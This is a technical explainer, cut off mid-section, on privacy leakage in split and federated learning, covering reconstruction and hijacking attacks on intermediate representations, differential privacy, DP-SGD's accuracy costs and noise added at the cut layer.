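# Differential privacy and representation-level defences in distributed deep learning

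## What is exchanged in distributed deep learning, and who can misuse it

In distributed deep learning, several parties train or run a single neural network without showing each other their raw data. Often one party, such as a hospital bound by privacy law, has the data and another has the computing power. They have to exchange numbers computed from the data, namely the outputs of the network's inner layers or corrections to its weights. A party that receives these numbers can often reconstruct the private data from them, even though the numbers look meaningless to a person.

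A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable weights. In training, the network makes a prediction for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Backpropagation works from the last layer to the first, and at each layer it needs only the gradient from the next layer and the numbers that passed through during the prediction. Two parties can therefore hold different layers of one network and train it together.

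### One training step of split learning

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, proposed this arrangement, now known as split learning. The client, who owns the data, holds the layers up to a chosen cut layer. This part is the encoder, f. The server holds the remaining layers, g. One step runs as follows:

1. The client passes a batch of examples x through the encoder and obtains z = f(x), the intermediate representation (many papers call it "smashed data").
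2. The client sends z to the server, together with the labels y, the correct answers for those examples.
3. The server passes z through g, compares the predictions with y to get the loss L, and backpropagates through its own layers, updating their weights.
4. At the cut layer the server has ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to every number the client sent, and returns it.
5. The client continues the backpropagation through f and updates the encoder's weights.

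These steps produce the same weights as training on one machine, because of the chain rule. Several clients can take turns, each starting from the encoder weights the previous client left.

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) puts the first layers of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the client. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, these layers turn each photograph into 64 grids of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 numbers. The photograph itself has only 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the size of the representation alone does not force the encoder to discard anything. The returned gradient adds another 4,096 numbers per image, and over 100 passes through the data with five clients the traffic comes to 152.6 gigabytes.

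In this basic form, the server sees every label. A U-shaped split avoids this by having the client also keep the last few layers. The server sends its output back, and the client computes the loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider this especially important for language models. In those models, the label at each position is the next piece of the text, so a client that sends its labels also sends its text. The U-shaped split doubles the traffic.

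### Federated learning, vertical federated learning and split inference

In federated learning, every client holds a copy of the whole network, trains it on local data and sends the resulting weight update to the server. The server combines the updates from many clients and sends out the new model. Each update usually mixes the effects of many examples, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can hide which client contributed what. In split learning, by contrast, the server receives a separate representation for each example, and *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) points out that the server always knows which client sent it.

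Vertical federated learning is for parties who know different things about the same people. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a media platform that knows what its users watch and an advertiser that knows which of them bought the product. The two companies first identify their shared users through a protocol that reveals only the overlap. They then train as in split learning, with the platform as the client and the advertiser holding the labels. With more parties, each sends a representation of its own columns of data, and the server joins these representations. Actual use is still limited, according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

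Split inference, also called collaborative inference, happens after training. A client, such as a phone or sensor, runs the model's first layers on a new input and sends their output to a cloud server, which runs the rest. The client and server exchange no labels or gradients. With a language model, the client sends one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

| Setting | What the data holder sends | What comes back |
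|---|---|---|
| Split learning | A representation and a label for each example | A gradient at the cut layer for each example |
| U-shaped split learning | A representation for each example, later a gradient for the server's output | The server's output, later a gradient at the cut layer |
| Federated learning | A change to the weights of the whole network | The combined model |
| Vertical federated learning | A representation of its own features for each shared record | A gradient for each record |
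| Split inference | A representation of each input | Usually the prediction |

### What an attacker may want

An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the raw input, such as a photograph, a scan or a sentence, in what is called a reconstruction attack. An attacker may instead try to infer one attribute of the input, such as the sex of the person in a photograph, even when the network's task is unrelated to that attribute.

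Labels are a target wherever one party keeps them from another. In the advertising example, the attacker is the platform, which is in the client's position. It never receives the purchase records, but the server sends it a gradient for each user. For a yes-or-no label, that gradient equals (p − y) times a vector that does not depend on the label, where p is the predicted probability of a purchase and y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. Most people do not buy, and even those who might buy often don't, so the model rarely gives a buyer a probability near 1. As a result, p − y is usually large in magnitude for buyers and small for the rest, and the platform can pick out the buyers by the length of the gradient. Li and colleagues measured this with the AUC, here the chance that a random buyer has a longer gradient than a random non-buyer (0.5 would be guessing). It stayed above 0.9 at every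 stage of training they plotted.

Finally, an attacker who already has a record may want to know whether it was in the training set. This attack, called membership inference, matters when being in the set is itself revealing, as with the patients of one clinic. *P3SL* (2025) reports such an attack on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With no defence, the attack was right 75 to 77 per cent of the time at each of the first five possible cut layers.

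### Two kinds of attacker

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but keeps and analyses what it receives. The client cannot notice this, because the training does not change. A malicious server departs from the protocol, typically by returning false gradients. This gives it much more power, because the client updates the encoder with whatever gradient arrives, but it also leaves traces that a watchful client might detect. Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious client can also attack, by recovering typical examples of other clients' data.

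How much the attacker knows matters as much as how it behaves. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, distinguished a server that has the encoder's weights, one that can only feed inputs to the encoder and read the outputs, and one that has neither the weights nor this access. The weights are not always secret, since many companies build on published models. In split learning the client keeps them secret, and Gupta and Raskar based their case for its security on that secrecy. A layer with N outputs can have its outputs reordered in N! ways, and for 4,096 outputs an attacker who tried one ordering per second would need longer than the age of the universe. This calculation applies only to an attacker who tries orderings one at a time, whereas the later attacks on split learning train a substitute for the encoder or reshape the encoder itself.

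### Measuring how close a reconstruction comes

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the reconstruction. An MSE of zero means a perfect copy. Published attacks use pixel values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and the same pair of images has four times the error on the second scale. Some papers instead report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE) decibels, where M is the largest possible pixel value. A higher ratio means a closer reconstruction.

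MSE treats each pixel on its own, so it can miss structure that a viewer would see at once. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

The μ terms are the average pixel values in the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance between them. The small constants c and d prevent division by nearly zero. An image's score is the average over its windows. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. He et al. treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

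That threshold is a convention. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues found that SSIM agreed poorly with human judgements of reconstructed images, although *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) had described it as highly consistent with human perception. They attacked 14 classifiers, had five people judge whether each reconstructed image was recognisable, and ranked the classifiers by leakage according to the human verdicts and to each measure. The rank correlation between SSIM and the human verdicts was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Their reconstructions came from gradients of whole networks, not from representations at a cut layer, but there is no obvious reason why SSIM would agree better with human judgement in the second case. A modest difference in SSIM between two defences is therefore weak evidence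 that one hides more.

### Reconstruction with a trained decoder

A decoder is a second network that maps the encoder's representations back to inputs. To build one, the attacker collects images x₁, …, xₘ, obtains the encoder's output for each, and trains a network h to minimize the average of ‖h(f(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖². The attacker can then estimate the input behind each private representation with a single pass through h. This requires only pairs of inputs and outputs, not the encoder's weights.

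He and colleagues did this for split inference, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers (layers that process an image patch by patch). The SSIM of the reconstructions depended on where they cut the network and on which images they used to train the decoder:

| Images used to train the decoder | Cut after layer 1 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own training images | 0.9993 | 0.6939 | 0.3124 |
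| Other images of the same kind | 0.9992 | 0.6802 | 0.2196 |
| Random noise | 0.9996 | 0.2930 | 0.0440 |

If the network is split after one layer, the attacker can reconstruct the private images almost perfectly, whatever data it trains on. Splitting the network at a deeper layer protects the client better. The attacker then needs to train on images that resemble the private ones, but doesn't need the private images themselves.

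An attacker who has the encoder's weights can reconstruct an image without a decoder. The attacker starts from a blank image and adjusts it until the encoder's output matches the representation received. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) applies the same idea to text in split inference, adjusting token embeddings rather than guessing the tokens directly.

In split learning the server can neither query the encoder nor read its weights, and the encoder changes at every step. Evaluators sometimes get round this by giving the attacker representations paired with their original images. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), for instance, tests medical images with a decoder trained on such pairs, which favours the attacker. The attack in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need them. Its honest-but-curious server trains a stand-in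 encoder on its own set of similar images. The server holds its own layers, g, fixed during this training, so the stand-in has to produce representations that g can use. At the same time, the server trains a decoder for the stand-in.

This fails on its own because the stand-in fits the server's images too closely, so the decoder cannot reconstruct images from the client's representations. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the stand-in's outputs from the client's, and trained the stand-in to make its outputs harder to distinguish. A second discriminator helps make the decoded images look like real photographs.

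On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an MSE of 0.0212 on the 0-to-1 scale when the client held seven of the nine building blocks of a 20-layer ResNet. When the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client, the MSE was still only 0.0297. Shallower cuts and wider layers made the attack easier.

### Feature-space hijacking

A malicious server can make the client's encoder imitate one of the server's own, rather than the other way round. Pasquini and colleagues call this the feature-space hijacking attack. The server needs public images from the same domain as the private ones, for example any collection of faces if the clients train on faces. It does not need to know the encoder's design or the task.

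The server trains a pilot encoder together with a decoder that turns the pilot's outputs back into the public images. It also trains a discriminator D to give high scores to the pilot's outputs and low scores to the client's. When the client sends its representations, the server returns the gradient of log(1 − D(f(x))) instead of the gradient for the real task. This loss falls as D gives the client's output a higher score. The client follows the protocol and uses the gradient to update its encoder, whose outputs gradually become similar enough to the pilot's that the server can decode whatever the client sends.

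Pasquini and colleagues obtained accurate copies of handwritten digits within about 1,000 training iterations, and of celebrity faces within about 3,000. Moving the cut deeper slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error, unlike in He and colleagues' tests of a decoder against a fixed encoder. The difference makes sense because the server can also steer the training of the client's extra layers. A U-shaped split does not stop the attack either, because the server can still send any gradient. To infer an attribute, the server replaces its decoder with a simple classifier. In tests on face images, this inferred sex with more than 90 per cent accuracy and took fewer iterations than full reconstruction.

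The hijack harms the client's intended training. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the loss on the real task fell much more slowly under hijacking than under their passive attack, which produced only slightly worse images.

### Two responses

One defence is to add random noise to the training updates or to the representation. Differential privacy determines how much noise is needed to provably limit how far any single record or input can change the probabilities of what an observer sees. The other defence is to change what the encoder learns. Dependence-reduction defences such as NoPeek add a term to the training loss that measures the statistical dependence between the raw input and the representation, so that training reduces this dependence while keeping the information the task needs. Their designers test them by running attacks like the ones above and measuring how good the reconstructions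 are.

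## What differential privacy guarantees, and what noise on training updates leaves exposed

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as a statistic or a trained network. It holds if every result is almost equally likely with and without any one record. Someone who sees the result can then infer little about that record.

The randomness is necessary because anyone can combine exact results to work out one person's data. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe a company whose 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. The company hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Nobody can calculate a salary from either average alone, but the two together show that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000.

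### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. For Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, a record is an image with its label, and one of the two datasets contains it while the other lacks it. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets d and d′ and every set S of possible results,

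Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Either dataset can be d, so the limit applies in both directions. It must also hold for the most unusual record anyone could add, which is why people call the guarantee worst-case.

When δ is 0, a single record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who wonders whether a record is in the data should multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the result's probability with the record to its probability without it. At ε = 1, the odds therefore change by a factor of at most 2.72. The table shows the highest certainty an attacker can reach from an initial suspicion of 50 per cent or 1 per cent.

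| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | × 1.65 | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 | × 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | × 7.39 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 to 10 as the typical range for ε. At the top of that range, the formal limit allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether someone's data was used in training. Actual attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows, but the protection then depends on tests of those attacks rather than on the theorem.

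The δ term allows for rare results that break the e^ε limit. It should be far smaller than 1/n for a dataset of n records, because a procedure that always exposes someone by publishing one random record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

The usual way to satisfy the definition is to compute the exact result and add noise proportional to its sensitivity, which is the most one record can change it. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and ε below 1, a standard deviation of √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε times the sensitivity is enough. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 9.7 times the sensitivity. If nobody at Rick's company earns more than $1 million, one person can shift the average of 26 salaries by at most about $38,500, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about $373,000, which would make the published average useless. For a company of 26,000, the same guarantee needs a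 standard deviation of only about $373.

### Post-processing and composition

No further computation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee, as long as that computation has no access to the original data. Fioretto and colleagues state this condition. The property, called post-processing, covers attacks not yet invented and attackers who have other information about the people in the data.

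Composition is the rule for using the same data more than once. If one procedure satisfies the guarantee with ε₁ and δ₁, and another with ε₂ and δ₂, then releasing both results satisfies it with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, a post on differentialprivacy.org, attributes the success of differential privacy to this property, arguing that the greatest danger comes from combining pieces of information. Exact averages have no such rule, and two of them from Rick's company were enough to reveal a salary.

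The guarantee also weakens when one person has several records, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records. If a dataset is protected at ε = 2 per scan, a patient with five scans has a guarantee of only ε = 10, ignoring δ.

### DP-SGD

Ordinary training computes the average gradient over a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. One could train a network this way and add noise to the final weights. But nobody has a useful bound on how much one example can change those weights, and Abadi and colleagues point out that noise for the worst case would destroy the model. Their method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence at every step instead:

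1. The trainer puts each of the N training examples into the batch with probability q, independently of the others. The expected batch size is L = qN.
2. For each example i in the batch, the trainer computes a separate gradient gᵢ. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. The trainer clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Short gradients stay as they are and long ones shrink to length C. Adding or removing one example can now change the sum of the gradients by at most C, so the sensitivity is C.
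4. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. The trainer updates the weights with this noisy average.
6. A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total ε and δ over all steps.

Privacy accounting determines how much noise is needed. Random batches reduce the amount, because any given example is absent from most of them. If a training step satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε for the examples in its batch, it satisfies it with parameter ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for the whole dataset, where q is the fraction of the dataset in each batch. With ε = 1 and batches of 1 per cent, the parameter for the whole dataset is 0.017.

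Adding up ε over thousands of steps would still give a large total. Abadi and colleagues therefore track the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of Pr[M(d) = o] / Pr[M(d′) = o] for the result o that occurred. This loss varies with the random noise, and high and low values partly cancel over many steps, so the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. For 10,000 steps with batches of 1 per cent of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their accountant gives ε = 1.26. The best earlier composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same run.

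The guarantee covers the final weights, the weights after every step and, by post-processing, every prediction the network makes. It holds even if the attacker knows the training method, reads all the weights and controls every other training example. DP-SGD thus limits what anyone can infer from the model about any one training record, including whether it was in the training set.

### What private training costs in accuracy

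Noise and clipping both make training harder. Rao and colleagues, writing in July 2026, give these accuracies in per cent for image classifiers trained from scratch with DP-SGD at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Images | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 56.4 | 73.5 | 81.4 | over 95 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.6 | 84.2 | – | 93.1 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 68.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 (ε = 7.42) | 76.2 |

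Rao and colleagues still use the 2022 CIFAR-10 figures for private training as the standard to beat. Even at ε = 8, where the formal limit is very loose, the private classifier makes more than three times as many errors as one trained without privacy. The seemingly small gap for skin lesions can mislead, because about 67 per cent of the images in DermaMNIST show ordinary moles. A program that always answered "mole" would therefore score nearly as high as the private classifier at ε = 1.

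The drawback for language models is clearest in VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

This took an average batch of about 518,000 sequences over 100,000 steps. The batch has to be so large because the noise goes into every weight. With σ = 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise vector is about 19,000 C long, while each example contributes at most C. Dividing by 518,000 reduces the noise to about 0.04 C. In a batch of 1,000, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the largest possible average gradient. In *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's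 researchers therefore advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without privacy.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with a non-private model of the same size, Gemma 3 1B, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019 (scores in per cent):

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
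| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap on TriviaQA is especially wide, plausibly because the guarantee prevents the model from learning a fact that occurs in only one sequence. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially does not know such a fact, though it can generally supply information that many sequences contain.

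Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that models often replace the missing facts with false statements. They had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used a second model to split the text into single claims and check each against the real article. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although these articles postdate its training.

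Many developers use private training only for fine-tuning, in which they train an existing model further on a smaller private dataset. Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on articles about AI products too recent for it to know about. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With privacy, the share was 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, the latter no better than before fine-tuning. In this test, private fine-tuning left what the model already knew intact but added little new knowledge.

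The definition of a record matters as much as ε. VaultGemma's developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never completed the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them word for word, against 10.9 per cent for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats each copy as a separate record. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, and the joint guarantee for seven copies of a sequence weakens to ε = 14.

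### What the server receives in split learning

DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the weights and values computed from them. In federated learning, the server can be such an attacker. If a client trains its copy of the network with DP-SGD and sends only the resulting weight update, everything the server receives from that client is computed from noisy gradients. By post-processing, the client's privacy guarantee then covers the update as well as the model.

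In split learning, the client must send the server z = f(x) for each example in the batch at every training step. This is true even if both train their layers with DP-SGD, so that the finished network has the full guarantee. The noise has affected the weights of f, but the client computes z from the raw input x. Post-processing does not apply to z because this computation uses the original data again.

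The definition shows that the guarantee fails completely here. Suppose a server knows the encoder's current weights, as Abadi and colleagues allow their attacker to do, and we replace one photograph x in the batch with another, x′. Let S be the set of messages that contain f(x). The probability of S is 1 with x and 0 with x′, unless the encoder gives both the same output. The inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which for any ε holds only when δ = 1, a value that gives no protection.

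A server that does not know the encoder's weights is less certain about what it receives. But the privacy accountant does not calculate a limit on leakage in this case, and there is little reason to expect a good one. All the examples in a batch pass through the same encoder with the same noise in its weights, so the differences between them remain visible. In basic split learning the client also sends the labels, which noise in the weights does not hide.

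In split inference, a client who runs a new photograph through a published encoder has perfect differential privacy with respect to the encoder's weights (ε = 0), because the photograph was not used in training. Yet He and colleagues' decoder recovered such photographs almost perfectly when the network was split after its first layer.

### Hijacking a client that uses a private optimiser

Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested this gap in practice. They took the published code for the feature-space hijacking attack, in which false gradients steer the client's encoder towards outputs the server can decode. They changed only the client, which now clipped its gradients and added noise with a standard private optimiser from the TensorFlow Privacy library. Their main tests used MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten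 digits, in batches of 64:

| Client's privacy setting | Iterations | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 10,000 | Accurate |
| ε = 100 | 10,000 | Much better than at ε = 10 |
| ε = 10 | 10,000 | Poor, with the error still falling |
| ε = 10 | 100,000 | Very low error |
| ε = 0.5 | 100,000 | Much higher error than at ε = 10, still falling |

Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy can at most delay the attack. Their results support this for ε = 10. For ε = 0.5, the conclusion is an extrapolation, because the attack had not succeeded when they stopped. The error was falling, but it could have levelled off before the attack succeeded.

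The ε values are also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives δ as 0 in the set-up description and as 1/N in the MNIST experiment. Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0, so 1/N, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, is more likely. Gawron and Stubbings also don't report the noise multiplier or say whether they increased it for the longer runs. If they kept it the same, 100,000 iterations would use more of the privacy budget than 10,000, and the true ε would be higher than the stated one.

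They also tried the attack on Fashion-MNIST with one class of item missing from the server's own images. When the missing class was T-shirts and tops, the attack still recovered the shapes of the client's T-shirts, but it recovered less of the logos if the client used the private optimiser. When the missing class was bags, which resemble nothing else in the dataset, the server reconstructed some of the client's bags as shoes. The private optimiser made these images blurrier, but the bags no longer came out as shoes and their general shapes were visible. Reconstruction quality evidently depended on how closely the server's images resembled the client's, with or without noise.

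Gawron and Stubbings tested a different defence on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a network meant to classify faces as male or female. Before training, they compressed the photographs with principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of a few fixed patterns. They kept four patterns in one test and two in another. After up to 100,000 iterations, the server's reconstructions no longer showed identifiable people, though Gawron and Stubbings warn that some distinctive features might survive.

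This works because the server cannot recover details that the client removed before encoding the image. The same loss of detail can harm the client's own task, and the paper does not report the classifier's accuracy on the compressed photographs. A server could still infer attributes such as sex, which the compressed images must retain for the classifier to work.

### Why the theorem still holds

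The attack is consistent with the theorem behind DP-SGD, which concerns the encoder's weights. If the client's ε holds exactly, the hijacked encoder is almost equally likely to end up with any given weights whether or not a particular image of a 7 was in the training set. But if the server can decode the encoder's outputs, it can recover that image when the client sends it through the encoder, even if the weights do not reveal it.

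DP-SGD also has to allow the encoder to change in this way, because it is designed to let a network learn patterns that many examples share while limiting the effect of any single one. Pasquini and colleagues identified the server's control over what the client's network learns as the main weakness of split learning. The server can use that control to train the encoder to produce outputs that the server can decode, which is a pattern shared across examples. Each batch pushes the encoder in a similar direction, whereas the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly averages out. Gawron and Stubbings note that the attack requires only that the client's part of the network can learn successfully, which any useful private optimiser must permit.

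The guarantee is also doubtful when only the client uses a private optimiser, because the proof assumes that one example affects the sum of gradients only through its own clipped gradient. In split learning, the server trains its layers, or its discriminator, on representations without noise, then uses the trained layers or discriminator to compute the gradients for later examples. An image from an early batch can therefore influence the gradients of many other images, and the noise does not account for this. Even the encoder's weights may then have weaker protection than the stated ε.

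Gawron and Stubbings recommend using a privately trained split network only where the data owners trust whoever receives its outputs, for instance when an owner runs the whole model on its own data. A client that does not trust the server must randomise the message it sends. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes this approach, local differential privacy, in which users add noise on their own devices before sending anything. This protects them even if someone intercepts the data, but it reduces accuracy more. In VaultGemma's training, one draw of noise protected every sequence in a batch of half a million. When a client sends a single representation, the noise protects only that input, so it must be large enough to hide the difference between that input and any other.

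## Adding calibrated noise to the representations themselves

To satisfy local differential privacy at the cut layer, the client must randomise each representation so thoroughly that almost any message could have come from any input. The inequality with ε and δ is the same as for datasets, but it compares the messages from any two inputs instead of the results from two neighbouring datasets. At small ε, the server must be almost unable to tell which of the two inputs it received, even if one is a photograph of a cat and the other a photograph of a lorry. The guarantee therefore hides everything about the input, including the class that the server is supposed to predict.

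### Clipping and noise at the cut layer

The client can meet the definition in four steps:

1. It computes the representation z = f(x).
2. It clips z to a maximum length C, just as DP-SGD clips gradients.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.
4. It sends the result.

The sensitivity is 2C because two clipped representations can point in opposite directions. In DP-SGD it was C because one dataset lacks the example, so the example contributes nothing to that dataset's sum.

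Without clipping, the client would have to know the most the encoder's output can change when the input changes. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) point out in *DP-Forward* that this has no limit for the attention layers of language models, even when the change of input is slight. Clipping works for any encoder, so the guarantee for a single message holds even if a malicious server has trained the encoder to be easy to decode.

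The noise is large. With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 2 × 4.845 / 0.5, or about 19.4. The ResNet-18 client described earlier sends 4,096 numbers per photograph, so the noise vector has a length of about 19.4 × √4,096 ≈ 1,240, while the representation has a length of at most 1.

The server does not have to weigh all 4,096 coordinates equally, though. If it knows that a message came from one of two inputs with exactly opposite representations, it can measure the message along the line that joins them. The two representations are 2C = 2 apart on that line, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 19.4. The server's best guess is then right with probability Φ(C/σ), which is 52 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

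Accuracy of 52 per cent is of little use to an attacker, but the same limit makes the representations nearly useless to an honest server. Any yes-or-no task with equally common answers requires telling two groups of inputs apart, so no network on the server could answer correctly more than 52 per cent of the time.

Laplace noise is an alternative that achieves δ = 0, but the client must then clip the sum of the absolute values of the vector's coordinates. This restricts a vector with many coordinates much more than clipping its Euclidean length does.

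### The accuracy ceiling

Local differential privacy limits accuracy whatever kind of noise the client uses. Suppose the inputs fall into k equally common classes. Before a message arrives, the odds that the input belongs to a given class are 1 to k − 1. With δ = 0, the message can multiply these odds by at most e^ε, so they become at most e^ε to k − 1. Whichever class the server picks, it is right with a probability of at most

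e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

This bound holds for every message, so it also limits the average, which is the server's accuracy. A positive δ raises the bound by at most δ.

| ε | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

A client can reach the ceiling exactly with randomised response, an old survey technique. The client works out the class itself, sends the true class with the probability in the formula, and otherwise sends one of the other classes at random. Du and colleagues use this to protect training labels. The technique does not help with split inference, because a client that already knows the class does not need the server.

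The ceiling applies to the classification of a single noisy message. It does not limit what a network can learn from many of them, because the noise partly averages out over the training set. A client could run the trained network on its own clean inputs and get much higher accuracy. In split inference, however, the server has only the noisy message, so the ceiling applies. A ten-class system then needs an ε of at least ln 81, or about 4.4, to be right 90 per cent of the time.

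### What a useful encoding must give away

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) examines the conflict between privacy and usefulness more generally. In its setting, a data owner encodes a training set and releases the encoded version, on which anyone can train an ordinary model. The encoding can be any procedure, random or not, and the paper lists local differential privacy as one example. The attacker picks two inputs with the same label, sees an encoding of one of them, and must say which one was encoded. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct answer minus one half.

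They prove three theorems, which differ in what they assume:

- The first concerns whole datasets of n examples. It assumes two yes-or-no tasks on the same inputs, each with equally common answers, where neither task is the same as the other or its opposite. The encoder learns about the task only from the labelled data. If models trained on the encoded data are at least 51 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs, except with probability β, some attacker can distinguish two datasets that differ in one example with an advantage of at least (0.99 − 2β)/3n.
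- The second concerns encodings of single inputs, made separately from the labels. It assumes that the same encoding serves many nearly independent tasks, and that the trained classifiers work on encoded inputs. An attacker can train a classifier for each task and use the list of their answers as a fingerprint of the input. The fewer errors the classifiers make, the better this works.
- The third allows an encoding designed for one task with equally common answers. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of at most e on the encoded inputs of each class. Then for any τ between 0 and 1, either an efficient attacker has an average advantage of at least ½ − e − τ, or someone can efficiently learn a classifier for the task that is at least 1 − τ accurate.

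For 60,000 examples, the advantage in the first theorem is about 0.000006, which is compatible with strong differential privacy. The third theorem matters more in practice. If nobody can efficiently learn a task to more than 95 per cent accuracy, and a classifier gets 90 per cent of the encoded inputs right, the attacker has an advantage of about 0.35 and picks the right input about 85 per cent of the time. The exception for near-perfect classifiers is necessary because an encoder that outputs only the correct label would hide every other difference between inputs.

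Carlini and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out protection against reconstruction. An attacker may need only one detail to tell two known photographs apart, but needs thousands to reconstruct an unknown one. For local differential privacy, the theorems add little to the ceiling, which already means the server must perform badly at small ε. They matter more for encodings claimed to keep accuracy high without noise. Such an encoding may prevent reconstruction, but outside the exceptional cases it cannot make inputs of the same class indistinguishable.

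### Tests on heart signals and images

Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, tested noise at the cut layer on electrocardiograms. They used 26,490 heartbeats of five types, half for training and half for testing, and a small network split after two convolutional layers. Without noise, the network classified 98.9 per cent of the test heartbeats correctly. But some of the 16 channels the client sent looked almost the same as the original signal, and the most revealing channel had a distance correlation of 0.89 with it (0 means independent and 1 is the maximum).

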